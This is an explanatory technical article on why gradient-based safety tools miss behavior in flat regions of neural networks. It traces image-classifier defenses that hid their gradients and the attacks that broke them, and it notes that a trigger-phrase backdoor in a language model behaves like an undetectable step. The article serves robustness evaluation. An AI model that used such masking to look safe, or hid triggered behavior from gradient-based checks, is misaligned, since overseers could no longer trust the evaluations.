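# Flat regions of model behavior that gradient-based safety tools cannot see

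## What a gradient measures, and where it measures nothing

A gradient is the rate at which a function's output changes per tiny change in its input. To train a neural network, software computes how the error on some examples would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Many tools for checking a trained model's safety use the same calculation. Researchers use gradients to search for inputs that make a model misbehave, to estimate which words or internal components produced an answer, and to train unwanted behavior away.

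A gradient takes little compute to calculate, but it describes the model's behavior only very close to one point. A flat region is a set of points where the gradient is zero or nearly zero, although a larger move would change the output. Inside such a region, a gradient-based tool returns a small number, just as it would if larger moves had no effect either.

The earliest artificial neurons had hard thresholds, so their output stayed constant except at a single jump. According to *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013), this flatness made gradient-based learning impractical and motivated the move to smooth units. Modern networks have fewer hard thresholds but many other flat regions. Some units level off at extreme inputs, and others output exactly zero for half of all possible inputs. The text that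 language models read also changes only in whole tokens (words or pieces of words).

### From a slope to an estimate

The textbook definition, as Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, give it, takes the ratio (f(w + δ) − f(w)) / δ and lets δ shrink to zero. For a function of many inputs, the gradient is the list of these slopes, one per input. Multiplying the gradient by the size of a change gives the first-order estimate of its effect:

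f(w + v) ≈ f(w) + ∇f(w) · v

As v shrinks, the error in this estimate shrinks faster than v does, but the definition puts no limit on the error when v is large. For example, f(x) = x² has slope 6 at x = 3. If x increases by 0.1, the estimated change in f is 0.6 and the true change is 0.61. If x decreases by 6, the estimated change is −36 and the true change is zero.

A network has gradients with respect to its inputs, its weights and its activations (the outputs of its internal units), and some of these can be zero at a point where others are not. An example is a network with one unit, y = v · ReLU(w · x − 3), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If w = 1, v = 2 and x = 1, the ReLU receives −2, so the activation and y are both 0. The gradients with respect to the input x and the weight w are also zero, so a gradient-based attack that changes x and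 a training step that adjusts w both stall at this point. But the gradient with respect to the activation is 2, because y is always twice the activation. Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an activation, could still use that gradient.

The chain rule explains the zeros. The gradient along any path through a network is the product of the slopes of its steps. From x to y the slopes are 1, then 0 for the rectifier, then 2, so the product is 0, and it would still be 0 if v were two million. One flat step therefore makes the path's gradient zero for everything upstream of that step, however steep the other steps are. A network's total gradient is the sum over parallel paths, so it can look normal while one path, possibly the important one, contributes nothing.

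### Four toy cases

In each row of the table the input makes a large move, and the first-order estimate is badly wrong.

| Case | Function and starting point | Move | Slope at start | First-order estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | sigmoid(x) at x = 10 | to −10 | 0.000045 | −0.0009 | −0.9999 |
| Dead unit | ReLU(x − 3) at x = 1 | to 5 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Threshold | step from 0 to 1 at 3, at x = 1 | to 5 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
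| Discrete input | e − e² at e = 0 | to 2 | 1 | +2 | −2 |

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At x = 10 its value is 0.99995, and the curve is nearly flat. Moving from there to x = −10 takes the output from almost 1 to almost 0, but the gradient at x = 10 underestimates that change by a factor of about 1,100. Softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities, flattens in the same way when one score is much higher than the rest.

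Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work a similar example with f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ. Moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034, so methods that use this slope rate the feature as "nearly irrelevant". Saturation is a property of the function, so any purely local method can make the same error. The integrated gradients method averages the slope along the whole path from 0 to 1 and recovers the full 0.993, but its result depends on the starting point and path.

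The rectifier in the second row outputs zero for every x below 3. A unit that outputs zero on one input is just inactive, but researchers call it dead when it outputs zero on all the inputs they examine. Its incoming weights then get a zero gradient on every example, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Adding noise can occasionally push such a unit over its threshold, but Bengio and colleagues worried that active units often get a signal to switch off while inactive ones rarely get a signal to switch on, so units that become inactive by chance tend to stay inactive.

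A step function's threshold is harder to detect from gradients than a rectifier's. ReLU(x − 3) has a slope of 1 once x passes 3, but a step is flat on both sides of its threshold, so its gradient at x = 5 gives no hint that the threshold is nearby. Every comparison in a computer program has this form. Blondel and Roulet note that the derivatives of such comparisons exist almost everywhere but are useless for passing gradients backward. The behavior of a language model that acts normally until a particular phrase appears in its prompt is close to a step function.

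Text poses a different problem. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and the output's gradient with respect to that vector is usually not zero. The gradient measures how the output would change if the vector moved slightly, but the moved vector would not match any token. In the toy case, the embedding is a single number, with the current token at 0 and the only alternative at 2. The score rises at first, to 0.25 at e = 0.5, where there is no token. Extrapolating from the gradient at 0 gives an estimated gain of 2, but swapping in the alternative lowers the score by 2.

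### Exact zeros, rounding and wrong directions

The step and the inactive rectifier have slopes of exactly zero, so rescaling or extra precision cannot recover a direction from them. The saturated sigmoid's slope is tiny but has the correct sign, so a method that uses only the sign can still work, provided the computer doesn't round the slope to zero.

Computers often round very small slopes to zero. In single precision, a common 32-bit number format, sigmoid(20) rounds to exactly 1, so the usual formula for the slope, s(1 − s), returns 0 instead of about 0.000000002. Long products can also underflow, meaning the result is too small for the format to hold. Eleven slopes of 0.000045 multiply to roughly 10⁻⁴⁸, which is below the smallest positive number in single precision, so the computer stores zero.

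*Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) found that a proposed defense for image classifiers appeared to work because its gradients were zero or nearly zero. The defense drove the network's sigmoid units deep into saturation. Accuracy was 97.2% on clean images and 96.6% after a standard attack, which shifts every pixel according to the sign of its gradient. In Brendel and Bethge's reproduction, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so the attack left the image unchanged. When they made the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient and tested the resulting images on the unmodified network, accuracy fell to 1.7%. This is an early example of gradient masking, in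 which a model looks robust because attacks cannot use its gradients.

Computing the gradient more precisely does not help when the correct gradient points the wrong way. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) considers a function made of a smooth part plus a stepped part. Almost everywhere, the gradient of the sum is the gradient of the smooth part alone, so the steps do not affect the direction an optimizer takes. Suppose a danger score equals −0.01x plus a jump of 1 at x = 3. A search for dangerous inputs that starts at x = 1 and follows the gradient uphill will move left, away from the jump. Inspecting the gradient would not reveal a flat region, because the slope is −0.01 everywhere except at the jump.

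### Why the failure gives no warning

The software raises no error in any of these cases, because zero is a valid gradient and the correct one for an input that really has no effect. An attribution tool ranks the affected component at the bottom, so a reader takes it to be unimportant. An attack with no direction to follow fails, and the reader concludes that the model is safe.

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes an extreme case of saturation, using recurrent networks whose inner workings were known in advance and whose degree of saturation could be adjusted. When the networks were almost completely saturated, gradient times input, which scores each symbol by multiplying its value by its gradient, produced all-zero heatmaps. Integrated gradients performed much better. An all-zero heatmap at least looks odd, but if only one path saturates, the heatmap looks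 normal and is missing one entry.

Statistical checks can give false confidence in a gradient estimate. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) studies robot simulations, where contact between objects produces sudden jumps. One example is a step function with random noise added to its input. Every sampled gradient is zero, so the average and variance are also zero, and the estimate appears perfect by the usual measure of uncertainty.

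Replacing the step with a steep ramp means the true average slope is no longer exactly zero, but much of the problem remains. Suh and colleagues call what remains empirical bias. For example, suppose a ramp of width 0.001 replaces the step at x = 3, and we sample around x = 1 by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Only about one sample in 18,500 lands on the ramp, where the slope is 1,000. The true average slope is 0.054, but about 95% of the time, every slope in a batch of a thousand samples is zero.

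### Finite intervention

The most direct remedy is to change an input or an activation by a finite amount, rerun the model and record the difference. For the sigmoid at 10, this gives −0.9999 without approximation. Researchers call this a finite intervention and commonly judge gradient-based estimates against it.

Interventions take more computation than gradients. One backward pass computes the slopes for all N parameters of a network together, while perturbing each parameter separately takes N times as much computation, according to Bengio and colleagues. An intervention also tests only the change that someone chose to make. In the threshold case, raising x from 1 to 2 leaves the output at 0, and a tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that x has no effect.

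### Relaxation and the straight-through estimator

Relaxation replaces a stepped or discrete function with a smooth one. Blondel and Roulet replace the step with a sigmoid of adjustable width. A narrow sigmoid stays close to the original function but is nearly flat away from the threshold. A wide one has a usable slope further out but matches the original less closely. For a choice among several options, the smooth version is a blend, such as 40% of one option and 60% of another, which the rest of the computation cannot always handle. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) deals with objectives that are defined only on the discrete options.

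The straight-through estimator keeps the true function and borrows only the slope. The model runs the hard step forward, and the backward pass uses the gradient of a smooth substitute. Bengio and colleagues, who named the method and credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, treated the threshold on the way back as if it simply copied its input. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) gives a compact recipe:

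output = stopgrad(hard − soft) + soft

Stopgrad makes the software treat the bracket as a constant. The two soft terms cancel numerically and leave the hard value. The gradient comes only from the soft term outside the bracket.

The borrowed slope differs from the gradient of the function that ran. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but this is not guaranteed with more layers. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) reports that the bias is low if the function that follows the discrete choice is roughly linear, and high otherwise.

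*AAC* (2026), a paper on a method for finding shortest paths, gives a counterexample in which the straight-through gradient has the wrong sign. Option A has the value 2 and option B the value −1. The score is the absolute value of whichever option the program picks, so A scores 2 and B scores 1. A blend with weight p on A scores |2p − (1 − p)|, or |3p − 1|. At p = 0.4 this score has a slope of +3, which correctly favors A. The straight-through gradient instead uses the slope of the absolute value at the hard choice, which is B when p = 0.4. That slope is −1, so the gradient comes out as −3. A step meant to raise the score therefore lowers p and shifts weight toward B, the worse option.

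Even so, the estimator often works. When Bengio and colleagues compared seven network variants on handwritten digits, networks with straight-through units had the lowest test error, at 1.39%. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) offers a reason, from work on sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. In the paper's design, each feature has a learned threshold. Moving the threshold slightly doesn't change the loss on a typical example, so the gradient is zero. But it does change the expected loss over all the data, because some examples are close enough to the threshold to cross it. A suitable straight-through slope estimates the gradient of that expected loss.

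*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) generalizes the link to randomness. If the smooth substitute is the cumulative distribution function of some random noise, its slope approximates the true gradient of a network whose units have that noise.

### Smoothing with noise

One can also add noise to the input explicitly and average the outputs. For the function that steps from 0 to 1 at x = 3, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to x makes the average output equal to the probability that x plus the noise reaches 3. At x = 1, this average is about 0.023 and rises toward the threshold with a slope of 0.054, while the original function has zero slope there.

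We have to average the outputs, because the step's gradients still average to zero. Blondel and Roulet give a formula that doesn't need the original function's gradient. It multiplies each output by the noise that produced it, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the results. Of a thousand samples at x = 1, about 23 will land beyond the step, all with noise of at least +2, and the formula will give roughly 0.054.

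Where the function is smooth, this estimate is often noisier than an average of gradients, so some methods switch between the two. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) introduces a lightweight test that detects nonsmooth regions and switches estimators there. It performed robustly on standard problems with jumps. On robot-control tasks, a method that controlled variance without looking for jumps also did well, and the paper concludes that variance is often the larger concern in practice.

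Smoothing helps only near the threshold. At x = −3 the threshold is six standard deviations away, and the average output is about one in a billion. The smoothed function still has a slope there, but a million samples will almost certainly all return 0, so the estimate is again zero with zero variance. Tripling the standard deviation raises the average back to 0.023 but also blurs every other detail of the function three times as widely. If the noise stays small, finding the one nonzero sample in a billion requires rare-event sampling.

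## Image classifier defenses that hid their gradients

Image classifiers provided the first well-documented cases of safety tests failing in flat regions. Between about 2015 and 2018, researchers proposed many defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, and tested those defenses with attacks that follow gradients. Several of the defenses relied on gradient masking, as did the saturated network that Brendel and Bethge broke. The defenses are now obsolete, but researchers still use the checks developed in response.

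### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defense that changes how a classifier learns. A classifier's last layer computes a score, or logit, for each class, and softmax turns the logits z into probabilities. Distillation adds a temperature T to the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

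A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The procedure trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for every training image. A second network of the same shape learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. The temperature goes back to 1 when the second network classifies new images.

The attack in their experiments tried to make the network choose a particular wrong class. It used gradients to choose pixels and set them to an extreme value, making at most 112 changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary network and 0.45% of the time against one distilled at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Distillation changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points.

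Distillation also shrank the gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰, which Papernot and colleagues considered an advantage. They reasoned that when gradients are large, small changes to an image can cause large changes in the output, so a defense should reduce them. They showed that a higher temperature makes every gradient smaller if the logits stay fixed, and expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1.

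But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained that a network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger, which cancels the division by T during training. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

For example, suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit leads by 300. During training, dividing the logits by 100 reduces the lead to 3, and the wrong class gets a probability of about 5%. At temperature 1, the wrong class gets e⁻³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to zero in single precision, as does the gradient. Dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which is largest, so the predicted label is the same at either temperature, and an image that fools the network at T = 100 also fools it at T = 1.

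Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again when computing gradients and changed how the attack ranked pixels. On MNIST, the modified attack made the distilled network assign the chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Its success rate against an ordinary network was 86%, so distillation had added no security.

A longer paper, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), took the softmax out of the search. For a target class t, the attack minimizes the size of the change to the image plus a multiple of

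max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, 0)

This quantity stays positive until the target's logit reaches the largest of the others, and a saturated softmax can't flatten it. The attack succeeded on every distilled network and image in the test. It needed larger changes than on ordinary networks, with the average Euclidean distance about a quarter higher on MNIST and four fifths higher on CIFAR-10. But the distance on MNIST was almost uncorrelated with the distillation temperature (−0.05), whereas the older attack's success rate had dropped from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100.

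Vanishing gradients did not explain every failed attack. A variant of the older attack used logits, so its gradients were not zero, but it gave equal weight to changes in all the logits, including those of classes with no chance of being predicted. When the logits were 100 times larger, these irrelevant changes kept the attack from making useful changes to the image. The fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel once according to the sign of its gradient, still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reported that simpler and earlier attacks can also get past distillation.

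Flat regions also appear in networks without any defense. For one loss function, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so an attack using that loss starts where the loss is almost flat. An attacker's own code can create another flat region. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and if the code clips them inside the function it is optimizing, a pixel far above 1 gets a zero gradient, so the attack cannot move it back. Carlini and Wagner avoided this by writing each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimizing over w.

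### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018, all claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

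The paper distinguishes three causes of hidden gradients. Shattered gradients come from operations that have no useful derivative or are numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from randomized defenses, where the gradient from one run may not apply to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defense that runs a network many times before classifying the image. Stochastic gradients need not be small, so they can make an attack fail even where there is no flat region.

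The two remaining defenses used adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs found by searching for its failures. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what was claimed.

**Backward-pass approximation.** Many defenses pass the image x through a preprocessing step g, such as JPEG compression, before the classifier f sees it. The step blocks gradients, but its output looks much like its input. To attack such a model, Athalye and colleagues do the following:

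1. Run the image through g and then f, exactly as the defended model does.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to g(x), the classifier's actual input.
3. Treat g as if it had copied its input, and use this gradient for x itself.
4. Move x a small distance in that direction, keep it within the allowed range, and repeat.

This is the straight-through estimator applied to an image instead of a network's weights. If g changes its input too much for step 3 to work, the attacker writes a smooth function that resembles g and uses its slope on the backward pass only. Using the smooth function on the forward pass as well was many times less effective against one defense and completely ineffective against another. Because the backward pass is approximate, each step's direction is slightly wrong, and the attack often needs more iterations than an ordinary one.

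Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of bits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each bit is a step function of the pixel. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with a ramp that has slope 1 above the bit's threshold, so a pixel's gradient is the sum of the gradients for its active bits. The defense's developers had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own attack, and the new attack reduced it to 0% with the same limit of 0.031 on the change to each pixel. When the defense also included adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone.

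**Averaging over randomness.** Another defense randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers attacked it using a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which reduced its accuracy to 32.8% on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. They called a search over more patterns "computationally impossible".

Athalye and colleagues drew fresh random transformations at every step, computed the gradient through each one, and adjusted the image along the average gradient. This works because the gradient of an average loss equals the average of the gradients when the transformations are differentiable. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten runs.

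Some defenses were both random and non-differentiable, such as image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images. A step function's gradients average to zero, so averaging alone was not enough against them, and the attack also used an approximation of the defense in the backward pass.

Backward-pass approximation also worked against PixelDefend, reducing its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 9%. PixelDefend's developers had considered a direct attack impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required.

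### Attacks without the model's gradients

An attacker who suspects that gradients are misleading can search without them. Such attacks differ in what they need from the model.

Score-based attacks use the model's probabilities or logits. The Square attack makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that increase the loss. Another approach estimates the slope of the loss for each pixel by finite differences. It measures the loss with the pixel raised by α and again with it lowered by α, then divides the difference by 2α. This takes two runs of the model per pixel, so attackers often change pixels in blocks. A finite difference can span a small flat region, but in a wide one it is zero, as the gradient is. Score-based attacks can also stall on a distilled network if they have access only to probabilities, because these round to exactly 0 and 1.

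Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label, which is a step function of the image. Small changes to a correctly classified image usually don't change the label, so they don't show which direction leads to an error. These attacks therefore usually start from an image the model already misclassifies and move it toward the original, keeping only the changes that leave it misclassified.

Transfer attacks create adversarial examples on a different model with usable gradients, then try them on the defended model. Carlini and Wagner used this method against distillation, creating examples on an ordinary network and requiring the wrong class to win by a set margin in the logits. A margin of 20 was enough for nearly all the examples to transfer between two ordinary networks, but 100% transfer to a distilled network required a margin of 40.

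Gradient-free attacks are usually weaker than gradient attacks when the model's gradients are accurate. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) reports that an adversarially trained network kept 42% accuracy under a gradient attack and 53% under the finite-difference version. If a gradient-free attack lowers accuracy more than a gradient attack does, the gradients are suspect.

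### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest gradient masking:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on how much it may change the image still fails sometimes.
- Random sampling near an image finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
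- A larger allowed change does not raise the attack's success rate.

The developers of thermometer encoding had published results that showed the second sign. Adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while their direct attack, with full access to the defended model, reduced it only to 80%.

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs of gradient masking might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense did not rely on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample. Parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add, masks gradients but shows none of the five signs.

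On 100 ImageNet classes, an adversarially trained network without the noise kept 50.9% accuracy under a ten-step attack that could change pixels by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. One version with noise kept 60.6%, but its accuracy dropped to 44.5% when Popovic and colleagues averaged 25 gradients at each step. Averaging pushed accuracy below that of the network without noise in all 16 comparisons, which covered two network designs and two limits on the change. The defense probably passed the checklist because noisy gradients still point roughly the right way, so attacks work better with more steps and larger changes, as they would on an undefended model. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the test, but caution that even this may miss some cases.

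### A misleading result from AutoAttack

In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks meant to make evaluations comparable. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the suite became popular because of its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse attacks. Three of its four attacks use gradients, and the fourth, Square, does not. One of the gradient attacks uses a loss built from a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this loss unchanged, so the trick behind distillation has no effect. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models and found all but one less robust than previously reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

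Boytsov and colleagues accidentally found a way to make the suite give misleading results. They put a small image-denoising network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, for at most one pass through the data and with a very low learning rate. The combined model was fully differentiable and contained a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients flow. They found no numerical faults, but gradient attacks mostly failed.

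They then combined three such models into an ensemble that picks one at random for each query. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for one network design with the denoiser.

| Attack | Single model | Randomized ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| Standard gradient attack | 88% | 89% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75% | 70% (including Square) |
| Square alone | 1% | 74% |
| Finite differences | 5% | 64% |
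| Backward-pass approximation | 0% | 3% |

Square exposed the single model's weakness but not the ensemble's. Square compares scores from one query to the next, which works poorly when different models produce them. The last attack ignored the denoiser on the backward pass because the denoiser barely changed the image.

The ensemble looked even more robust when the classifiers behind the denoisers had been trained on images with small adversarial changes. This version kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples made for the classifiers without their denoisers reduced its accuracy to 18.2%.

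AutoAttack works on some randomized models. On ensembles of three different designs without denoisers, it reduced accuracy to 29%, while a standard gradient attack left it at 64%. But its built-in version for randomized models contains only gradient attacks, so Boytsov and colleagues had to add Square themselves. One of the older warning signs did reveal the problem, since accuracy stayed above zero even when the attack could turn the image into any other image.

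### Robustness evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard tool for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Developers of new defenses also still use the warning signs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks a new defense for several of them, then reports AutoAttack results as further evidence that the defense does not hide gradients. These checks can expose masking, but the counterexamples from 2022 and 2024 show that they can't rule it out. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defense, provides stronger evidence.

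*Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". One study it covers found gradient masking in TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, under certain settings of batch size, learning rate and other hyperparameters. Another found that flawed gradients had made defenses that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it look more robust than they were. Fast, single-step adversarial training can also produce masking, as the next section describes.

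Spiking networks, whose units fire only when they cross a threshold, may also seem more robust than they are. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that one undefended design resisted attacks about as well as several leading defenses, and linked this to sparse input gradients. Sparse gradients hinder an attack even when adversarial examples exist, so claims that these networks are robust need to be tested with attacks that don't rely on those gradients.

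### Rounding in quantized networks

Quantization stores a network's weights, and often its activations, in fewer bits so that the network can run on cheaper hardware. Rounding has zero derivative almost everywhere, so rounding the activations flattens the gradient with respect to the image. An attack that uses this gradient then needs software to substitute a nonzero slope for the rounding step. Rounding the weights alone does not flatten the gradient, because the weights are constant during an attack.

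*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) studied binary networks, the extreme case of quantization, in which every weight is −1 or 1. A 20-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10 reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to about 0%. The same attack left accuracy at 27% for a network with binary weights and 78% for one with binary weights and activations. Restarting the attack from 20 random points reduced the second network's accuracy only to 59%.

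Part of the cause was the same softmax saturation as in distillation. If an attacker multiplies the logits by a number β, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image becomes

(p − y) · β · J

Here p holds the predicted probabilities, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and J holds the slopes of the logits. If β is too large, p rounds to y and the first factor becomes zero. If β is close to zero, so is the product. Gupta and Ajanthan chose values in between, which don't change any predictions, and accuracy on both binary networks fell to 0.02% or less. On a third network, with binary weights and activations, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less with scaling, compared with 21% under Square and 6% under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

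The warning signs were mixed here. Transfer attacks and varying the number of attack steps both pointed to masking, but allowing larger changes to the image raised the attack's success rate, as it would on a normal model. Binary networks for ImageNet, which usually keep their first and last layers in full precision and add scaling factors, showed no masking.

*AERIAL* (2026) attacked networks that classify brain-wave recordings, using simulated 8-bit arithmetic, and found little sign of the problem. Direct attacks on one quantized network reduced its accuracy to 22.57%, and attacks transferred from the full-precision version reduced it to 22.78%. If the quantized gradients had been hiding weaknesses, the transferred attacks should have reduced accuracy clearly more than the direct ones.

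Quantizing an image classifier to lower precision disrupts its gradients more, but attacks designed on the full-precision version can still transfer. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2024) compared the gradients of full-precision and quantized classifiers. For attacks that spread small changes over the whole image, the gradients' cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) fell to 0.08 at 2 bits. Small, conspicuous patches designed on a full-precision network fooled it 87% of the time on CIFAR-10 and fooled its 2-bit version 74% of the time. On ImageNet, success fell further, from 98% to 52% in one comparison. These figures don't show how much robustness quantization added, because a patch designed for the 2-bit network might have succeeded more often.

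Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that vanishing gradients also give a false sense of security for quantized language models on personal devices and company servers. Their reason is that an attacker can build an attack on a full-precision copy of the model and then use it on the quantized one.

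## Fast adversarial training and its sudden collapse

Adversarial training held up against the attacks that broke the masked defenses of 2018, but it also depends on gradients, because its training images come from a gradient attack on the current model. If that attack stops working, the model trains on nearly harmless images, yet the training loss still looks good.

### Searching for the worst input

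Adversarial training tries to solve a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

The inner maximization searches for the change δ to the image x that most increases the loss L. The outer minimization adjusts the weights θ to lower that worst-case loss. Finding the true maximum is NP-hard, so training uses an attack to approximate it.

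The fast gradient sign method takes the least compute because it uses a single step, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). This step would maximize the loss exactly if the loss were linear over the allowed range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes a small step, clips each pixel's total change to between −ε and ε, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) report in *Fast is better than free* that training with N steps typically takes N times as long as usual. On their hardware, the original seven-step recipe for CIFAR-10 took about 83 hours, which is why one-step training was attractive.

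### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a model can do well against a one-step attack by making the attack weaker instead of becoming robust. The weights affect both the loss and the gradient that the attack follows, so training can settle on weights for which the gradient leads to harmless images.

A small ripple in the loss is enough to send a one-step attack in the wrong direction. Suppose an image has one adjustable pixel, δ can range from −1 to 1, and the loss is 2 − δ + 0.1 sin(30δ). The loss is highest at δ = −1, where it is 3.10. But at δ = 0 the ripple makes the slope +2, so a one-step attack starting there moves to δ = +1, where the loss is 0.90. Training would then use 0.90 as the worst-case loss. If the attack started from a random point instead, the slope would have the correct sign about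 63% of the time.

The gradient in this example is large, as it was in a real network that Tramèr and colleagues studied, an ImageNet classifier trained against one-step attacks. Its average gradient norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary network of the same design. The loss curved sharply close to each image, so the slope there was a poor guide to the loss further away. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. This is gradient masking without a flat region, but the one-step attack fails for the same reason it would fail in a flat region, because it extrapolates from the local slope.

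Attacks computed on other models revealed the weakness. A one-step attack computed on the trained network itself produced a 26.6% error rate, while the same attack computed on a different, undefended network produced 36.3%. Adversarial images made using the trained network were also less effective against other models, so the network had not simply memorized how to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues proposed adding adversarial examples made on other, fixed models to the training data, because the model being trained cannot weaken those examples.

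### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues revived one-step training by starting each attack from a random point within the allowed range. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, their method reached 46.1% accuracy under a strong PGD attack after 12 minutes of training. Seven-step training with the same engineering speedups reached 50.7% in 69 minutes.

The method was fragile, though. Starting the attack from the unaltered image, or raising the step size from 10/255 to 16/255, produced networks with about 85% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. These networks became fairly robust early in training, then lost that robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). Wong and colleagues named this sudden loss catastrophic overfitting.

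Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such run. The collapse came around epoch 23:

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the one-step attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Someone who measured robustness only with the one-step attack would have seen it double. Gradient alignment is the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, averaged over images. At 0.95, the loss is close to linear and one step is a good approximation. At 0.05, the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, so the slope at the image barely predicts the slope a short distance away.

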